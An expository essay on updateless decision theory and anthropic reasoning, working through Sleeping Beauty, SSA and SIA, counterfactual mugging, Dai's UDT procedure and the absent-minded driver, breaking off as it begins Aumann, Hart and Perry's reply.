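# Updateless Decision Theory and Anthropic Reasoning Across Possible Universes

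## Self-location puzzles and the rules proposed for them

Anthropic reasoning starts from the fact that every observation requires an observer in a position to make it. For example, life's evolution on Earth is not evidence that life evolves easily on similar planets, so long as it would have evolved somewhere. Anyone who considers the question will live on a planet where intelligent life evolved, or trace their origin to one, however rare such planets are. Bostrom (2002) uses this example in *Anthropic Bias* to introduce observation selection effects, the biases that arise because someone has to exist to observe the data.

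Decisions get harder when an agent has several instances, each of which is one occurrence of its decision procedure at a particular place and time in a particular universe. Memory loss, copying, or a universe large enough to contain duplicates can produce instances that cannot tell themselves apart. The puzzles concern what such an agent should believe about which instance it is, and whether that belief settles what it should do. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which the cryptographer Wei Dai introduced in 2009, tries to do without this belief. A UDT agent looks for the rule of conduct that does best when all its instances follow it, across all the universes it considers.

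### Sleeping Beauty

Most of the literature begins from a puzzle that *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) brought into philosophy. Robert Stalnaker named it after seeing examples of this kind in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday and then let her sleep until the experiment is over. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this in advance, and the wakings feel exactly alike. When she wakes, what credence, or degree of belief, should she have that the coin landed heads?

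One answer is 1/2, because the coin is fair and Beauty knew she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the toss by waking. The other is 1/3, because if the researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times, they would expect about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails. Frequencies cannot decide between the two answers, because heads would account for half of the runs but a third of the wakings, and one must already know which to count.

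The puzzle involves two kinds of ignorance. Beauty does not know how the coin landed, so she does not know which universe is actual. If she learned that it landed tails, she would still not know whether it was Monday or Tuesday, and no further fact about the tails universe could help her, since that universe contains both mornings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes an example from David Lewis that involves only the second kind. Two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which god he is.

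A possible world is a complete way things could be, and here it means the same as a possible universe. A centred world is a possible world with a marked position in it. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) allows the mark to be a place, a time or a particular observer. Beauty's problem has two possible worlds and three centred worlds: Monday-heads, Monday-tails and Tuesday-tails. A self-locating belief is about who, where or when one is, and someone who knows every fact about the world can still be uncertain about this.

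Elga argued for 1/3 by comparing the three positions. Suppose Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails. Monday-tails and Tuesday-tails feel the same to her, and the same facts about the world hold in both, so she should divide her credence evenly between them. The two are therefore equally probable before she learns anything. Now suppose she learned instead that it was Monday. The researchers could toss the coin on Monday night, since they wake her on Monday either way, and the timing of the toss should make no difference to her. Her credence in heads should then be 1/2, because the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. So Monday-heads and Monday-tails are also equally probable, and each of the three positions gets a credence of 1/3.

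The even division between Monday-tails and Tuesday-tails rests on a principle of indifference, which Adlam denies is rationally required. Without that principle, Tuesday-tails may have any credence x, and the argument shows only that heads has credence (1 − x)/2, which can be anything up to 1/2.

Elga was the first to point out that the conclusion is strange even with the principle in place. Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she has learned nothing about the world and has not yet been given the drug. This violates Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. In the version at issue, someone who is certain of holding a given credence tomorrow, with no new information and no mental mishap in between, should hold it today. Elga concluded that Reflection fails here. When Beauty wakes, the date is relevant to the toss in a way it was not on Sunday. Her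 credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday, and her overall credence is a weighted average of the two.

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, traces the puzzle to three attractive ideas that cannot all be true. The ideas are that Beauty should give heads credence 1/2 when she wakes, that she should give it credence 1/2 after learning that it is Monday, and that she should move from the first credence to the second by ordinary Bayesian updating, which means eliminating the possibilities the news excludes and rescaling the rest. Elga rejects 1/2 on waking. Lewis, replying to Elga in 2001, kept it and rejected 1/2 on Monday. Double halfers keep 1/2 both times and reject the ordinary updating rule.

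### Sampling rules and reference classes

Two general rules lie behind most of these positions. One is the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA). Under SSA, an observer keeps each universe's ordinary probability, then reasons as if randomly drawn from the observers of a certain set, the reference class, within that universe. Bostrom motivates it with a dungeon of one hundred prisoners, ninety in cells painted blue on the outside and ten in cells painted red. A prisoner who cannot see the paint should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell. Few people object to this, but they disagree about cases where the number of observers depends on which universe is actual.

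The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) tells observers to reason as if they were randomly drawn from all the observers who might exist, which makes universes with more observers like them more probable. In Beauty's case, each waking counts as an observer. SSA first gives heads and tails 1/2 each, then divides the 1/2 for tails equally between Monday and Tuesday. Monday therefore has credence 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and when Beauty learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises from 1/2 to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. Under SIA, each of the three wakings starts with credence 1/3, so Monday has credence 2/3, and learning that it is Monday raises her credence in heads from 1/3 to (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2.

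| Rule | Monday-heads | Monday-tails | Tuesday-tails | Heads, after hearing it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, all wakings in the reference class | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Double halving, tails split evenly | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

To see how the three are related, let P(w) be the ordinary probability of universe w, n the number of observers in w who belong to the reference class, and k the number of those whose evidence is the same as one's own. SSA makes the credence in w proportional to P(w) × k/n, and SIA makes it proportional to P(w) × k. Double halving is SSA with a reference class that contains only observers with exactly one's own evidence. Then n equals k, the fraction is 1, and every universe that contains such an observer keeps its ordinary probability relative to the others. When Beauty hears that it is Monday, her reference class shrinks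 from all the wakings to the informed Monday ones. Each universe has exactly one of these, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

SSA's results depend heavily on the reference class, and there is no settled way to choose it. Bostrom imagines two rooms. The first holds a person however a coin lands, and the second holds something only if the coin lands heads. You know what that something would be, and you learn that you are in the first room. If it would have been another person, SSA treats your being in the first room as evidence that the second is empty. If it would have been a rock, you can infer nothing, since you could not have found yourself being a rock. It is less clear what to infer if it would have been a chimpanzee, or a person who has never heard of the experiment. Beauty's credence in heads on waking also depends on the reference class. If the class contains only the indistinguishable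 wakings, her credence is 1/2. Bostrom also considers a class that includes the rest of her time in the experiment, such as Monday afternoon after she has heard the date. One of her three observer-moments (short stretches of experience) is then an uninformed waking if the coin landed heads, and two of four are if it landed tails, so her credence in heads is (1/3)/(1/3 + 2/4) = 2/5. If the class also includes a great many outside observers, equally many in both universes, her credence approaches 1/3.

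SIA escapes this, as Bostrom's version shows. He treats SIA as a supplement to SSA, which says that one's own existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. In his Incubator example, a machine tosses a coin and creates either one man with a black beard or two men, one with a black beard and one with a white. (Bostrom assigns tails to the single man, the reverse of Beauty's coin.) A man in the dark who uses SSA alone gives the single-man outcome a probability of 1/2, then 2/3 once the lights come on and he sees that his beard is black. If he adds SIA, he starts at 1/3 and moves to 1/2 when he sees his beard. SIA multiplies each universe's probability by n and SSA multiplies the result by k/n, so n cancels and the size of the reference class has no effect. Bostrom's usage has caused some confusion because later writers, including Armstrong, use "SIA" for the combined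 rule, as the table does.

Bostrom rejects both forms of SIA because they treat one's own existence as evidence for universes with many observers. The Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment is meant to show that this reasoning leads to implausible conclusions.

*A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer 2015) raises a problem for double halfers too. It examines the rule of eliminating the possible worlds that one's evidence excludes and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest, which amounts to double halving when applied to Beauty. In Conitzer's variant, Beauty always wakes on both days. The researchers show her the result of one fair coin on Monday and of another on Tuesday, and she cannot tell the coins apart. Suppose she sees heads. Her credence that the coins match should surely be 1/2, since the result of one fair coin carries no information about whether the other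 matches it. But her evidence excludes only the world where both landed tails, so the rule gives the three remaining worlds probability 1/3 each, and the coins match in only one of them. She would also arrive at 1/3 if she saw tails, so on Sunday she can foresee that her credence will drop from 1/2, though neither observation justifies the drop. If the researchers then tell her the day, two worlds remain and she returns to 1/2, this time with no sleep or drug in between.

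A halfer can get the right answer here by counting all the wakings in the reference class, as SSA did in the table. The world where both coins landed heads then counts double, because both of its wakings show heads, and the credence in a match is 1/2. But in the original puzzle, the same class again gives Lewis's credence of 2/3 in heads on Monday. Beauty would then know on Sunday that she would become more confident of heads however the coin fell, and a bookmaker could exploit the change with a pair of bets. The wider class also makes her credence depend on wakings she knows she is not having. If the researchers let her sleep through the tails days, the heads wakings are unchanged, but SSA now puts a match at 1/3 when she sees heads, whereas SIA gives 1/2 in both versions.

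Bostrom later defended a hybrid of the standard views in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, arguing that it only appears to violate Bayesian updating. Adlam reaches double halving by a different argument. On this view, there may be a rationally required way to distribute credence over whole possible worlds, but there is never a required way to divide a world's credence among the positions inside it. SIA has the better record in these small cases, but it moves Beauty's credence in heads to 1/3 when she has learned nothing about the world.

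### Why credences do not fix a choice

Even if philosophers agreed on Beauty's credence, she would still need a decision theory, and the two standard ones disagree about cases like hers. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected causal effects. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news, given what it indicates about everything else.

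Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone, or take both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. A follower of CDT takes both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is in the closed box and taking both yields $1,000 more in either case. A follower of EDT takes only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the box is full. The expected value of taking only the closed box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, against 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 for taking both.

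One can also step back and evaluate a policy, a rule that assigns an act, or a probability for each act, to every possible observation. A policy is ex ante optimal if it is best as judged before the agent learns anything about its own situation. In Newcomb's problem the agent sees the same two boxes whatever the predictor did, so a policy comes down to one choice, and if the prediction tracks the policy, the best one beforehand is to take the closed box alone. The LessWrong Wiki's *Updateless decision theory* describes UDT in these terms, as a search for the best mapping from observations to actions across a probability distribution over whole histories of the world. (LessWrong is an online forum where much of the work on UDT first appeared.)

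Beauty will make the same decision on Monday and Tuesday, though neither decision causes the other. An agent's choice and the predictor's prediction are linked in a similar way. EDT lets Beauty take the link between her decisions into account, while CDT does not. Armstrong observes that an evidential decision theorist using SSA generally makes the same choices as a causal decision theorist using SIA. To see why, suppose Beauty cares about the total gain across all her wakings. Let an act bring a gain of v at each waking in universe w, and let w contain k wakings.

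- With EDT and SSA, her credence in w is P(w), and her act is news of k identical acts. Each universe contributes P(w) × k × v.
- With CDT and SIA, her credence in w is proportional to P(w) × k, and her act brings about a single gain. Each universe again contributes P(w) × k × v, apart from a scaling factor that is the same for every act.

CDT with SIA and EDT with SSA rank every act alike. Both count a gain per waking under tails twice as much as one under heads, and they differ only in whether the factor of two comes from Beauty's beliefs or from the consequences of her act. EDT with SIA applies the factor twice, so tails gains count four times as much, while CDT with SSA leaves it out. Beauty's choices therefore don't reveal what she believes about the coin. The calculation also assumes that she adds up the gains from all her wakings, which depends on her values and not on any theory of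 credence.

Dai came to decision theory through this difficulty. Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) opens with Sleeping Beauty, followed by "indexical uncertainty in general", meaning uncertainty that can be stated only with words like "I" and "now". Newcomb's problem comes near the bottom. In a comment on the list, Dai traced the interest to a 1997 post, written without AI in mind, about how people would handle probabilities once minds could be copied. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists a "copying related probability question" for September 1997, twelve years before the post that introduced UDT.

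The central idea dates from well before 2009. Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, called the choice of a reference class a serious problem and imagined an oracle without consciousness, which most proposed reference classes would exclude. The oracle simulates all possible worlds and finds every instance of itself that is about to answer the same question. It works out what would happen if all those instances gave each possible answer, then gives the answer with the best consequences. It never considers which instance it is. Dai suggested that people facing a bet on a coin could do the same.

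Jacques Mallah, a physicist, objected on the mailing list that decision theory and anthropic reasoning have different aims, since the first is about maximising something and the second is about gaining information. Dai answered that "anthropic reasoning can't exist apart from a decision theory", because otherwise nothing would constrain it. That is too strong as it stands. The laws of probability constrain credences whatever one does with them, and Conitzer's example counts against a rule of belief without any bets. But those constraints have not been enough to settle Beauty's credence, and the oracle can act without settling it.

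In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, the LessWrong contributor cousin_it concludes that until Beauty learns the day, she can act as if there were no fact about whether it is Monday or Tuesday. If she looks for the best policy instead of the right credence, she first needs the oracle's description of every universe under consideration and of each point in it where her decision occurs.

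## Writing a decision problem as a set of possible universes

Eight years after imagining the oracle, Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, represented each universe the oracle would have to consider as a computer program. The post does not use the name "updateless decision theory", but according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, the theory it describes later became known as UDT1.

### The procedure

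The decision-maker is an algorithm, S. Its input, X, is a string of bits that encodes all its memories and sensory data, and its output string, Y, is its decision. S can also read its own source code. Dai asks what S should compute.

Suppose S returns Y on input X instead of some other output Z. Every program that calls S with input X then receives Y, and anyone who knows such a program can trace the difference through the rest of its run. If the agent cares how certain programs run, it can choose the output that makes them run the way it prefers. Dai extends this to the physical world by viewing a universe as a program that calls S wherever an instance of the agent makes a decision. Such a program is a world-program. (Programs that contain a logical equivalent of S count too.)

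The full procedure has four steps.

1. List the world-programs P1, P2, and so on. An agent that does not know which universe is actual lists all the candidates.
2. Specify a utility function U. An execution history Ei is a record of everything that happens when Pi runs. U gives a number to each combination ⟨E1, E2, …⟩, which contains one history for every program on the list.
3. On receiving X, find every call of S with input X in every program. For each possible output Y, form a probability distribution P_Y over the combinations of histories that would result if S returned Y on input X.
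4. Return the output with the highest expected utility.

The expected utility of an output Y is

EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩),

where the sum runs over all the possible combinations of histories. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restates the formula with M(X, Y, E) in place of P_Y, which makes it clear that the probabilities depend on the input as well as the output. For each pair of X and Y, they add up to 1.

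Instances of S first matter at the third step. Sleeping Beauty's problem needs two world-programs, one for heads and one for tails. The heads program calls S once with the input "I have just woken", and the tails program calls it twice with the same input. S does not need to work out which of the three calls it is answering, because it returns the same output to all of them. If Beauty wants to maximise her total gains, a gain at each waking counts twice in the tails program because it occurs there twice.

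This version chooses an output for one input at a time. Dai later corrected it to choose a whole policy at once, which matters when instances that observe different things have to coordinate.

### Why S does not renormalise

U can express preferences about combinations of universes, but an agent may also value what happens in each universe independently of the others. Dai notes that such preferences reduce to a probability distribution over the programs and a utility function for each program. If wi is the weight of program Pi, and EUi(Y) is the expected utility of its history when S returns Y on input X, the formula becomes

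EU(Y) = w1 × EU1(Y) + w2 × EU2(Y) + …

Some of these programs never call S with input X and do not depend on its output in any other way. Their terms add up to the same constant for every Y, so S can ignore them when choosing the best output. A Bayesian who eliminated these programs would also rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1, but this multiplies what is left of every option's expected utility by the same positive number, so it does not change the ranking.

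The LessWrong contributor AlephNeil (2010) explains in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* that UDT skips the Bayesian update and maximises expected utility using the prior probabilities. The LessWrong Wiki describes the original version as EDT with the observations dropped from the calculation. The observations, X, still matter because they determine which calls receive the output.

UDT and Bayesian updating often discard the same universes. If S's output for X matters only in universes where an instance of S observes X, then UDT ignores exactly the universes that a Bayesian eliminates. The methods can differ when something in a universe depends on what S would do on input X, even though no instance of S there ever observes X.

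The agent's existence gets no special treatment. A universe that contains no instances of the agent, and nothing that depends on the agent's output, only adds to the constant. A universe with many instances keeps its original weight, but the agent's choice may have more consequences there.

Dai applied this to the Presumptuous Philosopher a few weeks later, in *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher* (2009). In Bostrom's thought experiment, physicists have narrowed the candidates for a theory of everything to T1 and T2. The two are equally probable on the evidence, but T2 implies about a trillion times as many observers. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because T2 is already about a trillion times more probable.

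Dai turns this into a decision by supposing that the experiment costs $1, and that skipping it and assuming T2 leads to a disaster that kills someone if T1 is true. Under UDT, each theory's universes keep a total weight of 1/2, but S occurs about a trillion times more often in the T2 universes. So for every person killed by skipping the experiment, about a trillion individuals save a dollar each. An agent that adds up gains and losses over all instances will skip the experiment unless it values a life at more than about a trillion dollars, so it acts much as the philosopher recommends. An agent that uses the same weights but rejects this way of adding can run the experiment. Dai concludes that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems".

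### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, March 2009) introduced a problem in which the Bayesian and updateless methods recommend different acts. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. Omega now appears, explains all this, and tells you that the coin landed tails. You had never heard of the arrangement, and you will never meet Omega again.

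Once you know how the coin landed, paying only costs you $100. Before the toss, being disposed to pay has an expected value of −$100 × 1/2 + $10,000 × 1/2 = $4,950, and being disposed to refuse has an expected value of $0.

Dai writes the problem as a short program that runs once for each side of the coin. (The program swaps heads and tails relative to Nesov's version, which the table keeps.) In the tails run, the program calls S with the input "tails". In the heads run, it calls a function that predicts what S would return on the input "tails".

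| Output of S on input "tails" | Tails universe, weight 1/2 | Heads universe, weight 1/2 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

After seeing tails, a UDT agent keeps the heads column that a Bayesian would delete, because the prediction in that column depends on what S returns on "tails". The agent pays if its utility is proportional to money.

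Omega does not have to be very accurate. Let p be the probability that it predicts payment if S pays, and q the probability that it predicts payment if S refuses. Paying changes the weighted total by $5,000 × (p − q) − $50, which is positive whenever p exceeds q by more than one percentage point.

CDT and EDT both refuse to pay after the toss, although an agent following either theory would have committed to paying if asked early enough. The LessWrong Wiki calls this dynamic inconsistency and explains when each theory's recommendation changes. Suppose Omega predicts the agent's choice by scanning and simulating it. Before the scan, a CDT agent would commit to paying, because the commitment would cause the simulated agent to pay too. After the scan, it would refuse to commit, even if it had not yet learned how the coin landed. An EDT agent that treats its choice as evidence about the simulation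 remains willing to commit until it sees the coin.

Self-locating beliefs can remove the disagreement. If the simulation is detailed enough to have experiences, an agent who hears "tails" may be the simulated one, in a universe where the coin really landed heads. Each universe then contains one instance with this experience, so SSA and SIA both give each universe a credence of 1/2. A CDT agent that cares about the money whichever instance it is will then pay, because it expects paying to be equally likely to cause a loss of $100 or a gain of $10,000. The LessWrong Wiki notes that EDT can reach the same answer in this way. UDT recommends paying even if Omega predicts by a method that creates no second observer.

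Nesov specifies that the coin lands tails in the overwhelming majority of quantum branches, and that you do not care about the rest. This is meant to rule out paying on the grounds that the coin lands both ways in a quantum multiverse, so another version of you really does receive the $10,000. He then asks whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is an example of winning. The calculation shows that paying is ex ante optimal, but it cannot settle this question alone, because someone who thinks that agents should judge their acts by what they now know can accept the arithmetic and still refuse.

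The answer also depends on which universes are on the list. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives you $10,000 if you would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the No-mega universes have a share p of the total weight and the Omega universes have the rest. A policy of paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Another commenter objected that the problem stipulates that Omega has appeared, whereas No-mega is very improbable. That is a good reason for a Bayesian to dismiss No-mega, but meeting Omega does not change a strict UDT agent's weights. Such an agent should pay only if it gave Omega's universes enough weight before meeting Omega.

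### Drawing balls from an urn

Dai's second example shows how a UDT agent can learn even though it never updates. An urn contains five red and five white balls. A program draws them one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, it calls S with the list of colours drawn so far, and S returns a probability that the next ball is red. If the ball is red, the program adds the base-2 logarithm of that probability to the score. If it is white, the program adds the base-2 logarithm of one minus that probability. The ensemble contains a program for each of the 10! orders in which the balls could come out, all with equal weight.

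Take the call where the input is "one red ball so far". Half of the orders begin with a white ball. The programs for these never make this call, so they contribute only a constant. In the others, the second ball is red in 4/9 of cases and white in 5/9. As a share of the whole ensemble, a = 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/9 of the weight is on orders that begin red, red, and b = 1/2 × 5/9 = 5/18 is on orders that begin red, white. S should return the r that maximises

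a × log r + b × log(1 − r).

Setting the derivative to zero gives a/r = b/(1 − r), so r = a/(a + b) = 4/9. This is the Bayesian answer, the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. UDT leaves out the renormalising step, but solving the maximisation problem produces the same division by a + b.

In Dai's sample run, S starts at 1/2, moves to 4/9 after a red ball, and moves to 3/8 after a second. The final score is about −7.98, as it would be for any order of draws. There are 252 possible sequences of colours, all equally probable, and the probabilities that S gives to the colours drawn always multiply to 1/252, whose base-2 logarithm is about −7.98. An agent that learned nothing and answered 1/2 every time would score −10.

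This works in the example because the logarithmic score rewards accurate probabilities and because each prediction affects the score only in universes where S has seen the relevant history. The second condition fails in counterfactual mugging. It might also fail in a wider ensemble, which could contain beings who reward or punish the agent for what it would do elsewhere. A participant in the discussion of Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) warned that, for this reason, a UDT agent with a broad prior will probably not learn. The reply was that a Bayesian with a strange enough prior has similar trouble, for example if it gives high probability to a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples.

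### Simple UDT

For most anthropic puzzles, source code and execution histories are more detail than one needs. Fallenstein (2014), in *SUDT*, offers Simple UDT, a toy version meant for solving such puzzles by hand. A problem has the following parts:

- a set of possible worlds, each with a probability P(w);
- a set of situations in which the agent may have to act, where a situation includes all the information available to the agent;
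- the acts available in each situation;
- an outcome o(w, π) for every world w and every policy π;
- a utility u for every outcome.

The agent follows the policy π that maximises Σ P(w) × u(o(w, π)), where the sum runs over all the worlds. To compute the sums, one can draw a table with a row for each policy and a column for each world, fill in the utilities, multiply each by the probability of its column, and add across each row. Which situations arise in which worlds matters only through its effect on the outcomes, and the formula has no separate term for it.

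One of Fallenstein's examples comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Omega makes a million copies of you and tosses a biased coin that lands heads one time in a thousand. After heads, every copy wakes in a green room. After tails, one copy wakes in a green room and the others in red rooms. Omega asks the copies in green rooms to choose H or T. If their choice matches the coin, humanity gets a very good future. Otherwise, Omega wipes humanity out. You only make a decision if you wake in a green room, so there are two policies, choosing H and choosing T.

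| Policy in green rooms | Heads, probability 1/1,000 | Tails, probability 999/1,000 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| T | 0 | 1 | 0.999 |

Simple UDT recommends T. Under SIA, a copy that finds itself in a green room should be about 1,000 to 1 confident of heads, since heads produces a million green rooms and tails produces only one. If the copy then reasons that all the copies in green rooms will choose alike, and that H very probably matches the coin, it chooses H. A population of copies that reasons this way loses everything in 999 tosses out of 1,000. Fallenstein allows that the credence may be right for someone who is curious about the coin, but considers it a mistake to use it in this expected utility calculation.

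A related problem, from the LessWrong contributor Psy-Kosh, replaces the copies with a million different people who all want the good outcome. After heads, Omega asks all of them, and they must all choose H. After tails, Omega asks one person at random, who must choose T. Each person's decision is now a separate situation, so there are 2^1,000,000 policies, but the chance of success depends only on how many people would choose T. If nobody would, the chance is 0.001. If n people would, with n at least 1, success is impossible after heads and has probability n/1,000,000 after tails. The overall chance is then 0.999 × n/1,000,000, which is highest, at 0.999, when all million would choose T.

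One commenter pointed out that this setup seems to require every coin toss to happen before the agent acts, and asked what happens if Omega decides whether to toss a coin only after seeing the act. One possible fix is to have each world specify how every coin would land if tossed. The commenter instead suggested modeling the problem as a one-player game tree.

Another commenter objected that the utilities in the table already determine the answer. Someone who cares only about the world they are in would assign no utility to outcomes in other worlds, and so would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging after learning how the coin landed. Fallenstein replied that an agent's values are part of the problem, and that a decision theory isn't meant to constrain them. Simple UDT therefore recommends paying only if the agent still cares about the other branch after learning which one it is in.

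### What the procedure takes for granted

In the worked examples, the effect of each choice and the value of each result are given. Dai's general procedure has to determine both, and the post lists each as an open problem.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about mathematical facts that one has not worked out. Evaluating an output Y requires working out how the world-programs would run if S returned Y on input X. But S is a definite program, so what it returns is a mathematical fact, and the statement that it returns Y is false for every Y except one. Standard probability theory gives mathematical falsehoods a probability of zero and has no ordinary way to condition on them. Dai assumes that S has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the probabilities. McAllister notes that the formalism does not specify how this subroutine works or how much of the world-programs' source code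 it can read. Dai treats even the rule of maximising expected utility as a placeholder until someone finds the right way to deal with mathematical uncertainty.

A variant of counterfactual mugging shows the difficulty. Omega uses a binary digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for $100 if the digit is 0. The agent cannot work out the digit in advance, but can do so once Omega appears. Commenters on Dai's post about the Presumptuous Philosopher disagreed about whether an agent that finds a 0 should pay. One argued that it should refuse and would lose nothing by this policy, because if the digit were 1, Omega's simulation of the agent would find a 1 and pay, so Omega would hand over the reward. The other replied that Omega predicts what the agent would do if the digit were 0, even when it is 1, so a policy of refusing forfeits the reward. Settling the disagreement requires saying what would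 have happened if a mathematical fact had been different.

The LessWrong Wiki entry on UDT, last edited in January 2025, still says that logical uncertainty lacks a proper formalisation. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, lists how to define such conditionals among the problems that nobody had definitively solved. The post adds that humans cannot read their own source code and inputs as strings of symbols, as UDT assumes agents can, so it is unclear how humans should reason about the logical links between their own decisions and those of others.

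Defining the utility function requires translating preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. This is trivial in Dai's program for counterfactual mugging, which has a variable that holds the agent's money. A program that simulated a universe from its physical laws would have no variable for money or for people. Someone would have to define which patterns in its execution history count as a person, and how good or bad each thing that happens to them is. If the translation is faithful, an agent that makes the programs run as it prefers will also serve the original preferences about the universe. Dai gives no method for producing a faithful translation.

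## Finding one policy for instances that cannot tell where they are

The absent-minded driver case avoids both problems because its payoffs are numbers and one line of algebra gives the results of each policy. It is hard instead because the driver's choice at one exit determines whether he reaches the next, and he cannot tell the two exits apart.

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the problem with a man in a bar planning his midnight drive home. He needs to take the second exit off the highway, which has a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another. According to the LessWrong Wiki's entry *absent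 minded driver dilemma*, only his poor memory links his two decisions, and no predictor is involved.

### The plan made in the bar

If the driver cannot randomise, he has two policies. Leaving at every exit gives him 0, and continuing at every exit gives him 1. He can do better by tossing a coin at each exit, because he may then continue at the first and leave at the second. A fair coin gives him an average of 1.25. Tossing a coin in the bar would not help, because he would still follow one of the two original policies.

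Let p be the probability that he continues at any exit he reaches. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so his planned payoff is

V(p) = p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

The derivative, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3. In 900 journeys with this policy, he would expect to reach the disastrous area 300 times, home 200 times and the motel 400 times.

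### Second thoughts at the exit

Suppose the driver cannot randomise and has planned to continue. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, more than the 1 he expects from his plan. But if this reasoning makes him leave, it would have made him leave at the first exit too. He must therefore be at the first exit, where he should continue.

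Piccione and Rubinstein found this paradoxical because nothing has happened to justify a change of plan. The driver's preferences are the same, and he was certain in the bar that he would reach an exit.

The conflict remains when he can randomise. Let α be his credence that he is at the first exit. If he expects to use the same p from here on, his expected payoff is

α[p² + 4p(1 − p)] + (1 − α)[p + 4(1 − p)].

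The first bracket is the value of starting from the first exit, and the second is the value of starting from the second. With α held fixed, the best p is (7α − 3)/(6α), or 0 if that is negative. This equals 2/3 only if α = 1, so the plan is still optimal only if he is sure that he is at the first exit.

That certainty would be unreasonable. With p = 2/3, he reaches the first exit on every journey and the second on two journeys in three, so three-fifths of the exits he reaches are first exits. If he sets α to 0.6, the optimal probability of continuing under the formula is 1/3, and switching to it appears to raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8.

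The calculation combines two different policies. The credence of 0.6 assumes that he used 2/3 at the first exit, but the payoff assumes that he uses 1/3 from now on. If he reasons the same way at every exit, he would have used 1/3 before as well, so α would be 0.75 and the best p would be 1/2. Repeating the revision leads towards p = 4/9, the only value that the revision leaves unchanged. Piccione and Rubinstein call this policy, which leaves with probability 5/9, time consistent, but they point out that it is not optimal.

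One might instead let α vary with p during the maximisation. In general, α = 1/(1 + p), which is the credence that the Self-Indication Assumption gives if each exit reached counts as an observer. The expected payoff becomes

(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p),

which is greatest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, where it is about 1.67. No assumption about the past is out of date now, but the answer still differs from the plan.

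The numerator shows why, since it is exactly 2V(p). On a journey that passes the first exit, the driver can make the calculation twice, so the payoff counts twice, while the payoff of a journey that ends in the disastrous area counts only once. In the 900 journeys above, the payoffs total 1,200, or 4/3 per journey. But the driver reaches 1,500 exits, and if each exit is credited with the final payoff of its journey, the total is 2,400, or 1.6 per exit. Lowering p from 2/3 to 0.53 raises the average per exit and lowers the average per journey.

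| Method used at the exit | Probability of continuing | Average payoff per journey |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the plan | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Let α vary with p, maximise the average per exit | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Hold α fixed, revise until nothing changes | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Hold α fixed at 0.6, revise once | 1/3 | 1.00 |

The average per exit can still be the right quantity for a different problem. JBlack, commenting on dadadarren's *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities* (2021), imagined several identical selfish drivers, each deciding at one of the exits the car reaches and all receiving the winnings. In the original story, one driver gets one payoff per journey.

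### Changing the choice at one exit only

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny that there is any inconsistency. Their argument has two premises: at an exit, the driver can determine only what he does there, and he knows that whatever reasoning applies at one exit also applies at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) quote both premises in their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*.

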